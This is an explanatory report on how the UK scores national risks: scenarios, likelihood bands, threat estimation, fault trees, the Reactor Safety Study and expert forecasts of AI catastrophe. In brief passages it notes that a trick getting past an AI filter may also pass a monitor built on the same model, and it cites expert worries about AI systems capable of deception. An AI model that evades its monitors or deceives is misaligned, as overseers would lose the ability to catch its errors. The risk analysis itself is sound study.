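In January 2021, during the pandemic, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its 2019 method. The Academy consulted more than 130 people in departments, local resilience forums and other public bodies. It sent the government 13 recommendations that September and published a wider account in 2023, with 17 case studies of how other organisations handle risk.

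A cyber risk study that the consultancy KPMG carried out for an insurer is one of the more useful cases for new technologies. The analysts divided the threats by how much anyone knew about them. They modelled predictable attacks from past events and brainstormed attacks that were logical but had not happened. For severe and unpredictable attacks, they started from the damage and asked how the insurer would respond. Chemical plants assess what could go wrong regardless of the trigger, so a hurricane and a broken valve can lead to the same entry in the assessment.

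The Royal Academy of Engineering drew seven principles from these cases: work jointly across organisations, involve more people and communicate clearly, focus on impact, explore how risks depend on one another, consider a range of scenarios, use new data, and review each risk as often as it needs. Most of these are uncontroversial, but the Academy's advice on scenarios and likelihood is more specific.

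The engineers challenged the assumption that a country prepared for the worst version of a risk is also prepared for milder ones. COVID-19 is a good counterexample, because fewer people died than in the influenza scenario, but the response still required things that the influenza plan did not provide.

They also wanted a cross-government map of how risks interact. One hazard can trigger another, as rain triggers a landslide, or make another more likely, or strike at the same time and make the damage worse. Such maps can involve a lot of guesswork. In one case study, of British infrastructure for the National Infrastructure Commission, the modellers lacked data on which assets depended on which, so in most cases they assumed that nearby ones were connected. The engineers still thought the exercise worthwhile, partly because it brings together people who would have to cooperate in an emergency.

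They argued that likelihood should not be the main driver of priorities, because nobody can estimate it with much confidence for every risk. They proposed trialling a different matrix that sets impact against how well prepared the country is. This would direct attention to severe risks that nobody has prepared for, and show progress as risks moved across the grid. But almost any disaster has some chance of happening, so a government that is unprepared for two disasters and has money to prepare for only one still needs to know which is more likely. The engineers partly accepted this, and thought likelihood would remain useful for natural hazards and for emergencies where a government can't build up its response quickly.

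The government has adopted most of the main proposals at least in part:

| Recommendation | What the government has done |
|---|---|
| Write several scenarios for each risk | Requires them in its guidance, but presents them separately only where planning would differ |
| Map the links between risks | Has analysed linked risks since 2023; was still testing a digital tool for wider use in mid-2025 |
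| Assess chronic risks separately | Adopted |
| Review each risk according to need | Adopted, with updates several times a year |
| Bring in more outside challenge | Has set up expert advisory groups |
| Give likelihood less weight | Still plots impact against likelihood in the 2026 register |
| Try a matrix of impact and preparedness | Promised a pilot by 2026 and began work on it with the engineers in 2025 |

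Opinions of this record differ. In July 2024 the inquiry complained that the government had not clearly explained how it would carry out the engineers' recommendations more fully. Six months later, the Royal Academy of Engineering said it was pleased with the progress and welcomed the wider range of scenarios.

### An AI failure, written twice

The 2026 register has a new entry, "digital resilience failure", which officials based on the global IT outage of July 2024. That outage began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. The score for a similar failure of an AI system would depend heavily on who wrote the scenario.

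Suppose that hospitals, councils, banks and energy companies all use products built on the same AI model, to sort requests, keep records and schedule staff. The model's supplier releases a faulty update. An author could develop this in at least two ways:

| Part | Mild version | Severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | A faulty update | The same faulty update |
| Pathway | Scheduling and records fail in some hospitals | Services fail in several sectors, and each failure slows the others' recovery |
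| Scale | 2% of the population lacks health and care services | 20% lacks them, and payments and energy supply are disrupted |
| Duration | 12 hours | 7 days |
| Assumed response | The supplier restores the old version, and staff work on paper | The supplier cannot restore it quickly, and staff have little practice without it |

The consequence scores follow almost directly from the scenario. On the 2020 register's five-level scale, 2% of people losing health and care services for 12 hours indicated the second-lowest level, and 20% losing them for a week indicated the second-highest.

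Likelihood scores move the other way, because a more severe version of a scenario requires more things to go wrong. To take invented numbers, suppose a faulty update of this kind has a 50% chance of happening within five years. The severe version also requires that several sectors depend on the same model, that the supplier cannot restore the old one, and that staff cannot manage by hand. If each of these has a one in four chance, given the ones before it, the severe version has a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.8%. On the register's present scale, the mild version would be in the highest likelihood band and the severe one in the second-lowest. Readers could therefore see the same fault rated as likely and mild or as unlikely and severe, depending on which version the department had submitted.

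The assumed response matters particularly here. Assuming in the severe version that every hospital could switch to paper within an hour would remove much of the harm from the assessment, but hospitals would still suffer that harm unless someone had tested the switch.

Neither column covers a variation in which the model keeps running after the update and gives subtly wrong answers for weeks. The total harm, and even the scores, could be the same as in the severe outage. But a government that planned only for the outage would repeat the mistake made in planning for influenza, because paper records don't help staff who don't know that anything is wrong. Staff would need checks that detect bad answers, someone with the authority to switch the system off, and a way to find the patients and customers it had affected.

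### Too specific and too broad

An author can try to prevent that mistake by adding detail, but each detail makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as written. The Royal Academy of Engineering notes that a detailed scenario may be almost impossible in its exact form. If assessors took the wording literally, they would put nearly every scenario in the lowest likelihood band. They have to judge the chance of something similar and about as bad instead, and it would help if they said how similar it had to be.

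Narrow scenarios can also hide the total risk. If a technology could fail in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, but an assessor who scored only one of them would report 1%. The SARS-based scenario was too narrow in a more basic way, because it accurately described only one past outbreak, and the next coronavirus to reach the UK behaved differently.

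The opposite error is to describe the risk too broadly. In its 2019 corporate risk register, the Welsh Government dropped pandemic influenza as a specific risk and grouped all civil emergencies under "disruption event". Its most senior official, Andrew Goodall, later told the inquiry that the risks were "too generalised, and that probably gave some inappropriate assurance". Nobody can say how many people a "disruption event" would harm or what supplies it would require. The scenario "AI causes serious disruption" is too vague in the same way. One expert may be thinking of a day without a scheduling system and another of a month without electricity, so they may disagree about the probability only because they are imagining different events.

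A sensible compromise is to specify the harm and its duration exactly, because the scores depend on them, and to leave the cause open unless it changes what people should prepare. If it does change the preparations, as with an AI system that gives wrong answers instead of stopping, the risk needs another scenario. Disease X roughly follows this rule, since it fixes the share of the population that falls ill but does not name the pathogen. Leaving the cause open makes likelihood harder to assess, though. The evidence usually concerns particular causes, so the more causes a scenario allows, the more kinds of evidence an assessor has to combine. For pandemics, assessors can at least count past outbreaks of several diseases.

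## Estimating likelihood from records and threat intelligence

After writing a scenario, a department estimates its likelihood as a percentage and converts that into a score from 1 to 5. British officials use different methods for hazards and threats, but they put the results on one scale so that planners can compare a flood with a bombing. The Cabinet Office merged two assessments in 2019 partly to allow such comparisons. Even so, Madeleine Alessandri and Sir Patrick Vallance, who signed the foreword, told readers to concentrate on planning rather than on each risk's position on the matrix.

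| Score | Chance within the assessment period | Label on the intelligence yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | Five labels, from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

The labels come from the PHIA yardstick, named after the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. British intelligence analysts use it so that a word such as "likely" means the same range of percentages to everyone. The UK Government printed the two scales side by side in its 2025 register. The yardstick has more divisions above 25%, where an analyst judging whether an army will cross a border needs several words. An emergency planner needs to tell a 1 in 30 chance from a 1 in 300 chance, which have the same label on the yardstick, so the other scale has more divisions at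 low probabilities.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that each boundary between likelihood scores is five times the one below it, so a risk that scores 3 is roughly five times as likely as one that scores 2. In 2021 the House of Lords committee described an earlier scale on which each point meant a tenfold increase, so scores from older editions don't match today's. The present scale is coarse at both ends. A 1 in 600 chance and a 1 in a million chance both score 1, and a 30% chance and a 95% chance both score 5.

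A 5–25% chance has the second-highest score but the second-lowest label, so readers can get opposite impressions depending on which they notice. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, describes a pandemic as having "a high likelihood of occurring". This is understandable, because the UK Government itself calls the 5–25% band "High" in its guide to the 2026 register. Elliott Wilkes, a cyber security executive, made the opposite mistake in the trade magazine Professional Security in 2023. He noted that the government rated a major cyber attack "highly unlikely" and called this, in some respects, "a sign of progress", but the same band includes up to a one in four chance within two years. Quoting the percentage and the period without the adjective would avoid both mistakes.

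### From a record to a percentage

To estimate the likelihood of a hazard, the department relies on data, models and expert analysis. For a river flood, hydrologists can count how often the water has passed a certain height, and use a model to estimate the likelihood of floods higher than any on record. Experts then adjust for changes since measurements began, such as a warmer climate or new housing upstream.

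A record of this kind usually gives a rate per year, but the register needs the chance over five years. If an event has probability p in any one year, the chance of avoiding it that year is 1 − p, and the chance of avoiding it for n years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This assumes that the rate stays constant and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The answer is close to n × p for very rare events, but n × p overstates the chance of common ones. For example, an event with a 20% chance each year has a 67% chance of happening at least once in five years, while n × p gives 100%.

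Supereruptions fit these assumptions well. Geologists can date the deposits from eruptions over hundreds of thousands of years, and volcanoes take no notice of what people do. Willis and colleagues give a rate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about one supereruption in 15,000 years:

- over 5 years: 1 − (1 − 0.000067)⁵ ≈ 0.03%
- over 30 years: 1 − (1 − 0.000067)³⁰ ≈ 0.2%

The geological record has gaps, but only a large error would change a British score. If the true rate were three times higher, the five-year chance would still be only 0.1%, which is in the lowest band. Using Congress's 30-year period instead of five years makes a bigger difference. A hazard with a chance of more than 1% over 30 years can still get the lowest British score.

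Asteroids are an even better case, because astronomers can search for ones that might hit the Earth as well as count old craters. Objects about a kilometre wide hit the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, a 0.001% chance over five years. Astronomers have already found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none of those is on course to hit in the next century, so the present risk is lower than the long-run rate.

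Most records contain far fewer events. The largest solar storm since modern records began occurred in 1859. The House of Lords committee noted that nothing on that scale had happened since the start of the space age, although there had been some near misses. Assessors therefore have to extrapolate from smaller storms.

Influenza pandemics have a slightly longer record, but it still leaves their likelihood very uncertain. Officials quoted Matt Hancock a 3% annual chance, which is 14% over five years and would score 4. The record contains only three pandemics, though, so a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 a century, which gives a five-year chance of about 3% to 35%. The count alone is compatible with a score of 3, 4 or 5, so choosing between them requires expert judgement.

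Only one war has involved nuclear weapons. The number of nuclear states, their arsenals and their leaders have all changed since, so analysts disagree about how far the decades without another nuclear war show that the risk is low. Willis and colleagues report estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to above 80%. Spread evenly over a hundred years, 80% is about 1.6% a year, or 8% over five years, so these estimates would support any British likelihood score from 1 to 4.

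British officials still have to choose a score. On the UK Government's 2026 matrix, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies is in the 1–5% band, in the same cell as river flooding, although measurements could support only the flood score. Officials also give each score a confidence rating, which according to the Cabinet Office reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside factors such as world events. They draw this rating as lines extending from the dot on each risk's own page. The combined matrix in the 2026 guide shows only the risk numbers, so readers can't tell from it how confident officials are in each score.

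### How officials score a threat

For a threat, officials judge whether anyone intends to carry out the attack, whether they have the capability, and how vulnerable the target is. They combine these judgements into one percentage using the yardstick, and score it on the same five bands they use for hazards.

The published method has no formula for combining the three factors, but a successful attack needs all of them, so multiplying their probabilities is a reasonable approximation. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some group decides to attack a water plant in the next two years, a 25% chance that a group which has decided to attack can acquire the skills, and a 50% chance that the plant's defences then fail. The chance of a successful attack is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5%. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the result, so a planner who has no influence over a hostile group's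 intentions can still reduce the risk by strengthening the plant's defences.

Past attacks are still evidence about the three parts. Officials added a cyber attack on water infrastructure to the 2026 register because of reported attacks on the water sector. Those attacks show that someone has the intent and at least some of the capability, even though none was the disaster in the scenario.

Outsiders can check much less of an attack estimate than of a flood estimate. The Cabinet Office groups some of the most sensitive risks and plots the average of their scores. In the UK Government's 2025 register, the average likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3, and readers could not tell which targets had become safer. An average also understates the chance that at least one attack in the group happens. If one attack has a 20% chance and another has a 0.5% chance,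 their scores of 4 and 2 average to 3, which stands for a 1–5% chance, but the chance that at least one of them happens is above 20%.

The two-year period lowers threat scores further. An event with a 2% chance each year has these chances over longer periods:

- 2 years: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%
- 5 years: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%
- 30 years: 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

As a threat, judged over two years, this event scores 3. As a hazard, judged over five, it scores 4. Working backwards from the bands gives the annual rate that each score implies:

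| Score | Annual chance if it is a hazard | Annual chance if it is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |
| 4 | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |

A threat must have about two and a half times the annual rate of a hazard to get the same score. A planner who compares the two by score alone will therefore tend to underrate the threat, although the UK Government says the common scale allows "like-for-like comparison between risks". The cyber attack that Wilkes found reassuring had a 5–25% chance over two years, which at a constant rate would be 12–51% over five.

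Officials have a good reason not to forecast threats five years ahead, but they could still print an annual rate next to the score. Converting a two-year estimate into an annual rate requires no forecast beyond those two years.

### Whether a threat has a frequency at all

An annual rate is an odder measure for attacks than for floods. In *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, Blagden (2018) accepted that weighing severity against likelihood is a valuable rule of thumb for strategy, but argued that the British assessment would remain flawed until it dealt with nine limitations. Blagden returned to several of them when giving evidence to the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

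Foreign governments read whatever the UK publishes about them, so officials leave things out. The 2010 assessment named no hostile countries. Blagden thought this reticence, which led officials to speak of Russia as a diplomatic and commercial partner, helped explain why events in Ukraine shocked Whitehall. Not naming states also weakens the likelihood estimate, because intent has to be judged for a particular actor, and officials who won't name a state in public can't show how they judged its intentions.

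Blagden also worried that a defence ministry confident in its forecasts would keep only enough ships, fuel and munitions for the threats it expects, with none to spare for others.

Together, these points are a serious problem for any fixed frequency, because attackers, unlike rain, can change their target in response to defences. Suppose officials publish a low score for attacks on fuel depots and therefore stop paying for guards. A hostile state can read the score and see that the guards have gone, so the depots are now a better target than when officials made the estimate. If officials had published a high score and strengthened the depots, the attacker might have chosen a pipeline instead. Either way, publishing the estimate and acting on it would have changed the probability of an attack on the depots.

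The history of Pool Reinsurance, which insures British insurers against terrorism, is an example. The government and the industry set it up after the Provisional IRA bombed London's financial districts in the early 1990s, and at first it covered only damage from fire and explosions. Ed Butler, its chief resilience officer, told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning how the cover had grown. It added chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in 2003, and fires or explosions with a cyber trigger in 2018. After the attacks of 2017, it also added business losses without physical damage. The frequency of bombings in the 1990s would have been a poor guide to the likelihood of attacks that disrupted business without damaging property.

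Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment ‘flawed’* reports a similar complaint from the House of Commons Defence Committee, which criticised the government for assuming it could reliably predict which potential threats would become real.

The best reply is that probability can measure what assessors know, as Kaplan and Garrick treat it, rather than how often something happens. Assessors can know a good deal about a threat at a particular moment. Suzanne Raine, a Cambridge lecturer who had worked at the government's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that terrorism assessment works as well as it does because a dedicated body receives all the information available to the government, watches for tiny changes and can issue a formal warning on which somebody has to act. She compared this to measuring water levels every day. If attackers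 adapt, assessors should reassess the threat more often, and a two-year estimate with frequent updates is a sensible way to do that.

Attackers also can't adapt as freely as the objection implies. A government can change its intentions overnight, but building a weapon or training a team takes time and often leaves traces. Estimates of capability have usually been steadier than estimates of intent, so an analyst who is unsure what a group wants may still be able to rule out some attacks for the next two years.

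This reply works for threats that somebody watches closely, but Raine said in 2021 that many other national security risks had no equivalent system. Even an excellent warning of an attack next month does not help a minister decide whether to pay for a defence that takes ten years to build. Blagden wanted to keep the register public, with a prominent notice on the front page that it is not a crystal ball, and to make less use of forecasts to justify cutting reserves. Both changes seem compatible with Raine's approach: monitor threats closely for warning, and keep spare capacity for the attacks that monitoring misses.

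### When capability changes during the period

AI misuse weakens the part of the reply that depends on attackers' capabilities changing slowly. An analyst may have ruled out an attack because the group that wants to carry it out has no skilled programmer. If a new AI model can do the programmer's work, that judgement can be out of date the day the model is released.

The formula for a constant rate then no longer applies, and the assessor has to multiply the years separately. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance in the first year, and a new tool raises this to 5% in the second:

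P = 1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6%

At a constant 1% a year, the two-year chance would have been 2%, so the tool raises the score from 3 to 4. If the assessors think the tool has an even chance of arriving in time, they might average the two cases and report 4%, which scores 3. That average is a correct probability, but it isn't the chance in either case, and it doesn't show that the chance over the following two years will be nearly 10% if the tool arrives.

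AI can also increase the number of capable attackers, and the effect of this is easy to underestimate. The formula works for n attackers as well as for n years. Suppose that each group capable of a certain attack has a 0.1% chance per year of carrying it out successfully, independently of the others:

| Capable groups | Chance of at least one attack in two years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 3 |
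| 100 | 18% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 5 |

No group in this example is more hostile or skilled than the original ten. The numbers are invented, and real groups are not fully independent, since one good defence might stop all of them. But the example shows why lowering the barrier to entry can matter more than giving the same few people a better weapon.

Vulnerability may fall as capability rises, because defenders can use the same AI models to find and repair weaknesses. If capability doubles while vulnerability halves, the product of the three parts stays the same, so an assessor can't conclude from a more capable model alone that an attack has become more likely. Attackers probably have an advantage for a while, because a criminal can use a new model immediately, whereas a hospital or water company may need years to replace old equipment.

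For AI misuse, assessors should tie each likelihood estimate to a stated level of capability. For example, they might estimate that an attack has a 1% annual chance while it requires an expert team, and a 5% chance once a widely available model can do the experts' part. Tests of AI models can then help show which estimate applies, so officials can update it without waiting for an attack. Assessors would still have to justify both figures, and past records and intelligence reports may not be enough if nobody has yet attempted that kind of attack.

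## Estimating likelihood for a technology with no accident record

In the 1950s, American officials could not estimate the likelihood of a nuclear meltdown from past accidents, because commercial plants had never had one. They polled experts instead, and put the chance of the worst accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. They also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

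When a technology has no accident record, analysts have two main ways to estimate the likelihood of an accident. They can break the accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step from whatever evidence exists, and multiply the probabilities. Or they can ask experts for the overall probability, with safeguards against common errors in expert judgment. Studies of AI often combine the two by asking experts for the probability of each step.

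### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a first failure and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Suppose a hospital loses mains power in 10% of years and has two backup generators, each with a 5% chance of not starting.

| Mains | First generator | Second generator | Chance per year | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | 90% | Has power |
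| Fails | Starts | Not needed | 10% × 95% = 9.5% | Has power |
| Fails | Fails | Starts | 10% × 5% × 95% = 0.475% | Has power |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 10% × 5% × 5% = 0.025% | Goes dark |

Engineers estimated that a hospital would lose both mains and generator power about once in 4,000 years. No hospital has been open that long, but they needed only records of mains failures and generator tests to make the estimate.

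A fault tree works backwards from the unwanted event to its causes. The hospital loses power only if the mains *and* both generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. A generator fails if its battery is flat *or* its fuel line is blocked. If these faults are independent and have chances of 3% and 2%, the chance of at least one is 3% + 2% − (3% × 2%), or about 5%.

Multiplying 5% by 5% assumes that the two generators fail independently. But suppose both are in a basement near a river, floods cause one in ten mains failures, and half of those floods also disable both generators. The yearly chance of a flood cutting all power is then 10% × 10% × 50%, or 0.5%. Counting independent generator failures too, the hospital loses all power about once in 190 years, roughly twenty times as often as in the first calculation. Testing the generators on dry days would not reveal the problem,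 because each would still start 95% of the time.

The correct formula makes each probability depend on what has already gone wrong:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Engineers call floods of this kind common causes. They matter for AI because a company may protect a model with several safeguards that share a weakness. If a filter and a monitor run on the same underlying model, a trick that gets past one may well get past the other.

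### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of a new technology this way. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which involved 60 people over three years and cost about $4 million. The team used event trees to trace thousands of paths from a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, to a melted core. They used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, based on data about pumps, valves, and operator and maintenance errors.

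The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, the central estimate meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The study estimated that most core melts would kill nobody, and that an accident killing 1,000 people at one of the 100 plants was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many.

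The meteorite comparison was the kind of result the sponsors wanted. The study began under the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and was later taken over by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes in its *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* that officials hoped to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. In the executive summary, the team stated the low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified.

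After strong criticism, the regulator asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group included some of the study's earlier critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the method was sound but the error bounds were "greatly understated". They were sure an error factor of five was too small, but could not say what the right factor was, or whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low.

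Lewis and colleagues found some errors that overstated the risk and others that understated it. Rasmussen's team had made many cautious assumptions and had not allowed for operators improvising in an emergency, as staff had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. But the team had also handled failures with a common cause badly, and Lewis and colleagues doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

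Their most damaging example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and the chance for a single rod was about 1 in 10,000. They calculated two extremes:

- If the rods fail independently: (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.
- If 1% of single failures disable all three: 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

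They then multiplied the two extremes and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same extremes gives roughly one in a million, so an unsupported choice between two kinds of average changed the answer several hundredfold.

A test at a German reactor of American design was more informative because it revealed a real failure of the emergency shutdown system. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implied that shutdown systems would fail about 6 times in 100,000 when needed, four to five times the study's estimate. With so little data, Lewis and colleagues preferred an upper and a lower bound to a single number. They thought the trees were still useful for finding out how an accident could unfold.

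The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed about the size of the error. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the study's results were probably too pessimistic, and if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

The regulator disowned the executive summary, and its staff became wary of the whole method. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators, and Rasmussen's team had identified both as important contributors to the risk. Investigators called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the regulator was using it to review licences and prioritise inspections.

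The probability estimate has proved less accurate than the list of causes. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events worldwide in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count separately. The estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies fewer than one such event. If that rate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been 2 or 3%. At the estimate's upper limit of 1 in 4,000, it would have been about 60%.

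The comparison is loose, because the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Even so, it suggests the true rate was near or beyond the pessimistic end of the stated range. Fukushima also confirmed the reviewers' doubts about earthquakes and common causes, since one earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns.

### Asking experts

Even the Reactor Safety Study depended on expert opinion for many individual steps. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study, defended this by pointing out that the starting odds in horse racing are also opinions, yet over many races they match the results closely because the people who set them have seen thousands of races. But they worried about opinions on events that nobody had experienced, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe either, so the same concern applies to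 expert opinions about its likelihood.

The Delphi method is a common way to collect such opinions. Experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, read a summary of everyone else's, and revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Reading other people's reasons also reveals when two experts disagree only because they understood the question differently. But Delphi can't supply missing evidence, and a panel whose members share a mistaken assumption may become more confident in it.

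Performance-weighted methods give some experts more influence than others. In the best-known version, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers already know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer. Over 20 questions, about 18 of an expert's ranges should contain the true answer, so an expert with only eight that do is badly overconfident. The organisers give the most weight to experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow.

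The weights can greatly change the estimate. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 20%. A plain average gives 10.5%. If the first expert did much better on the test questions and gets 80% of the weight, the weighted average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8%.

Test questions can reveal overconfidence, but they are much less useful for judging who is right about a rare, distant event. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance over five years and another gives it 5%. If no catastrophe occurs, the first had given that outcome a 99.9% chance and the second 95%. The result favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1, so it would take many such periods to show which of them is more accurate.

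Short-term questions may also favor people who expect little change, because most things stay much the same over a year or two. That expectation is a poor guide to a technology that might change things abruptly.

### How forecasts of AI have scored

The best evidence on this comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the design. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast many short-term events as well as the chance of catastrophe by 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

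Superforecasters and experts differed most sharply over AI. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 0.4% and 3%.

The organisers have since scored the 38 questions whose answers are known, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One measure was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

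The experts did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on the published climate technology questions, so their success on AI doesn't show that they are also right about catastrophe. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps the experts simply expected faster change in every technology, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on hydrogen. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

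Individual forecasters from both groups also did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so the accuracy scores do not resolve the disagreement about AI.

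Discussion has not settled the disagreement either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between the first survey in 2025 and the eighth in 2026, the panel came to expect more from AI. Among experts who answered both surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

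The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe under different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow. The figure is 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress, which forecasters have so far tended to underestimate.

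Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities than experts, but for smaller disasters they give higher ones. The median superforecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gives 62%. So the superforecasters' doubts in 2022 were about harm on the largest scale, not about harm from AI in general.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for a much shorter period, based on a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if governments and companies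 took no new precautions. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, cost-effective precautions, this fell to 12%, and every risk stayed at 5% or more.

| Exercise | Harm from AI | Period | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
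| 2022 tournament | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.4% | 3% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics, mostly superforecasters) | 20% (worried experts) |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | – | 2% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | – | 10% |
| 2026 panel | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 70% | 62% |
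| 2025 Delphi study | 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | By 2030 | – | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |

The Delphi figures look more alarming than the panel's 2% and 10%, but much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe. The panel's definition requires about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also counted $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something such as democracy or privacy. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion in five years, although most people would not call that a catastrophe and AI is responsible for only part of it.

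The researchers also combined the answers differently. The tournament and panel figures are medians, which a few very high answers barely affect, but the Delphi figures are averages, which such answers pull up. The Delphi experts also rated only their own specialities, where they may be especially worried, and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

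The risks also can't be combined as if they were independent, because the categories overlap and share causes. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way.

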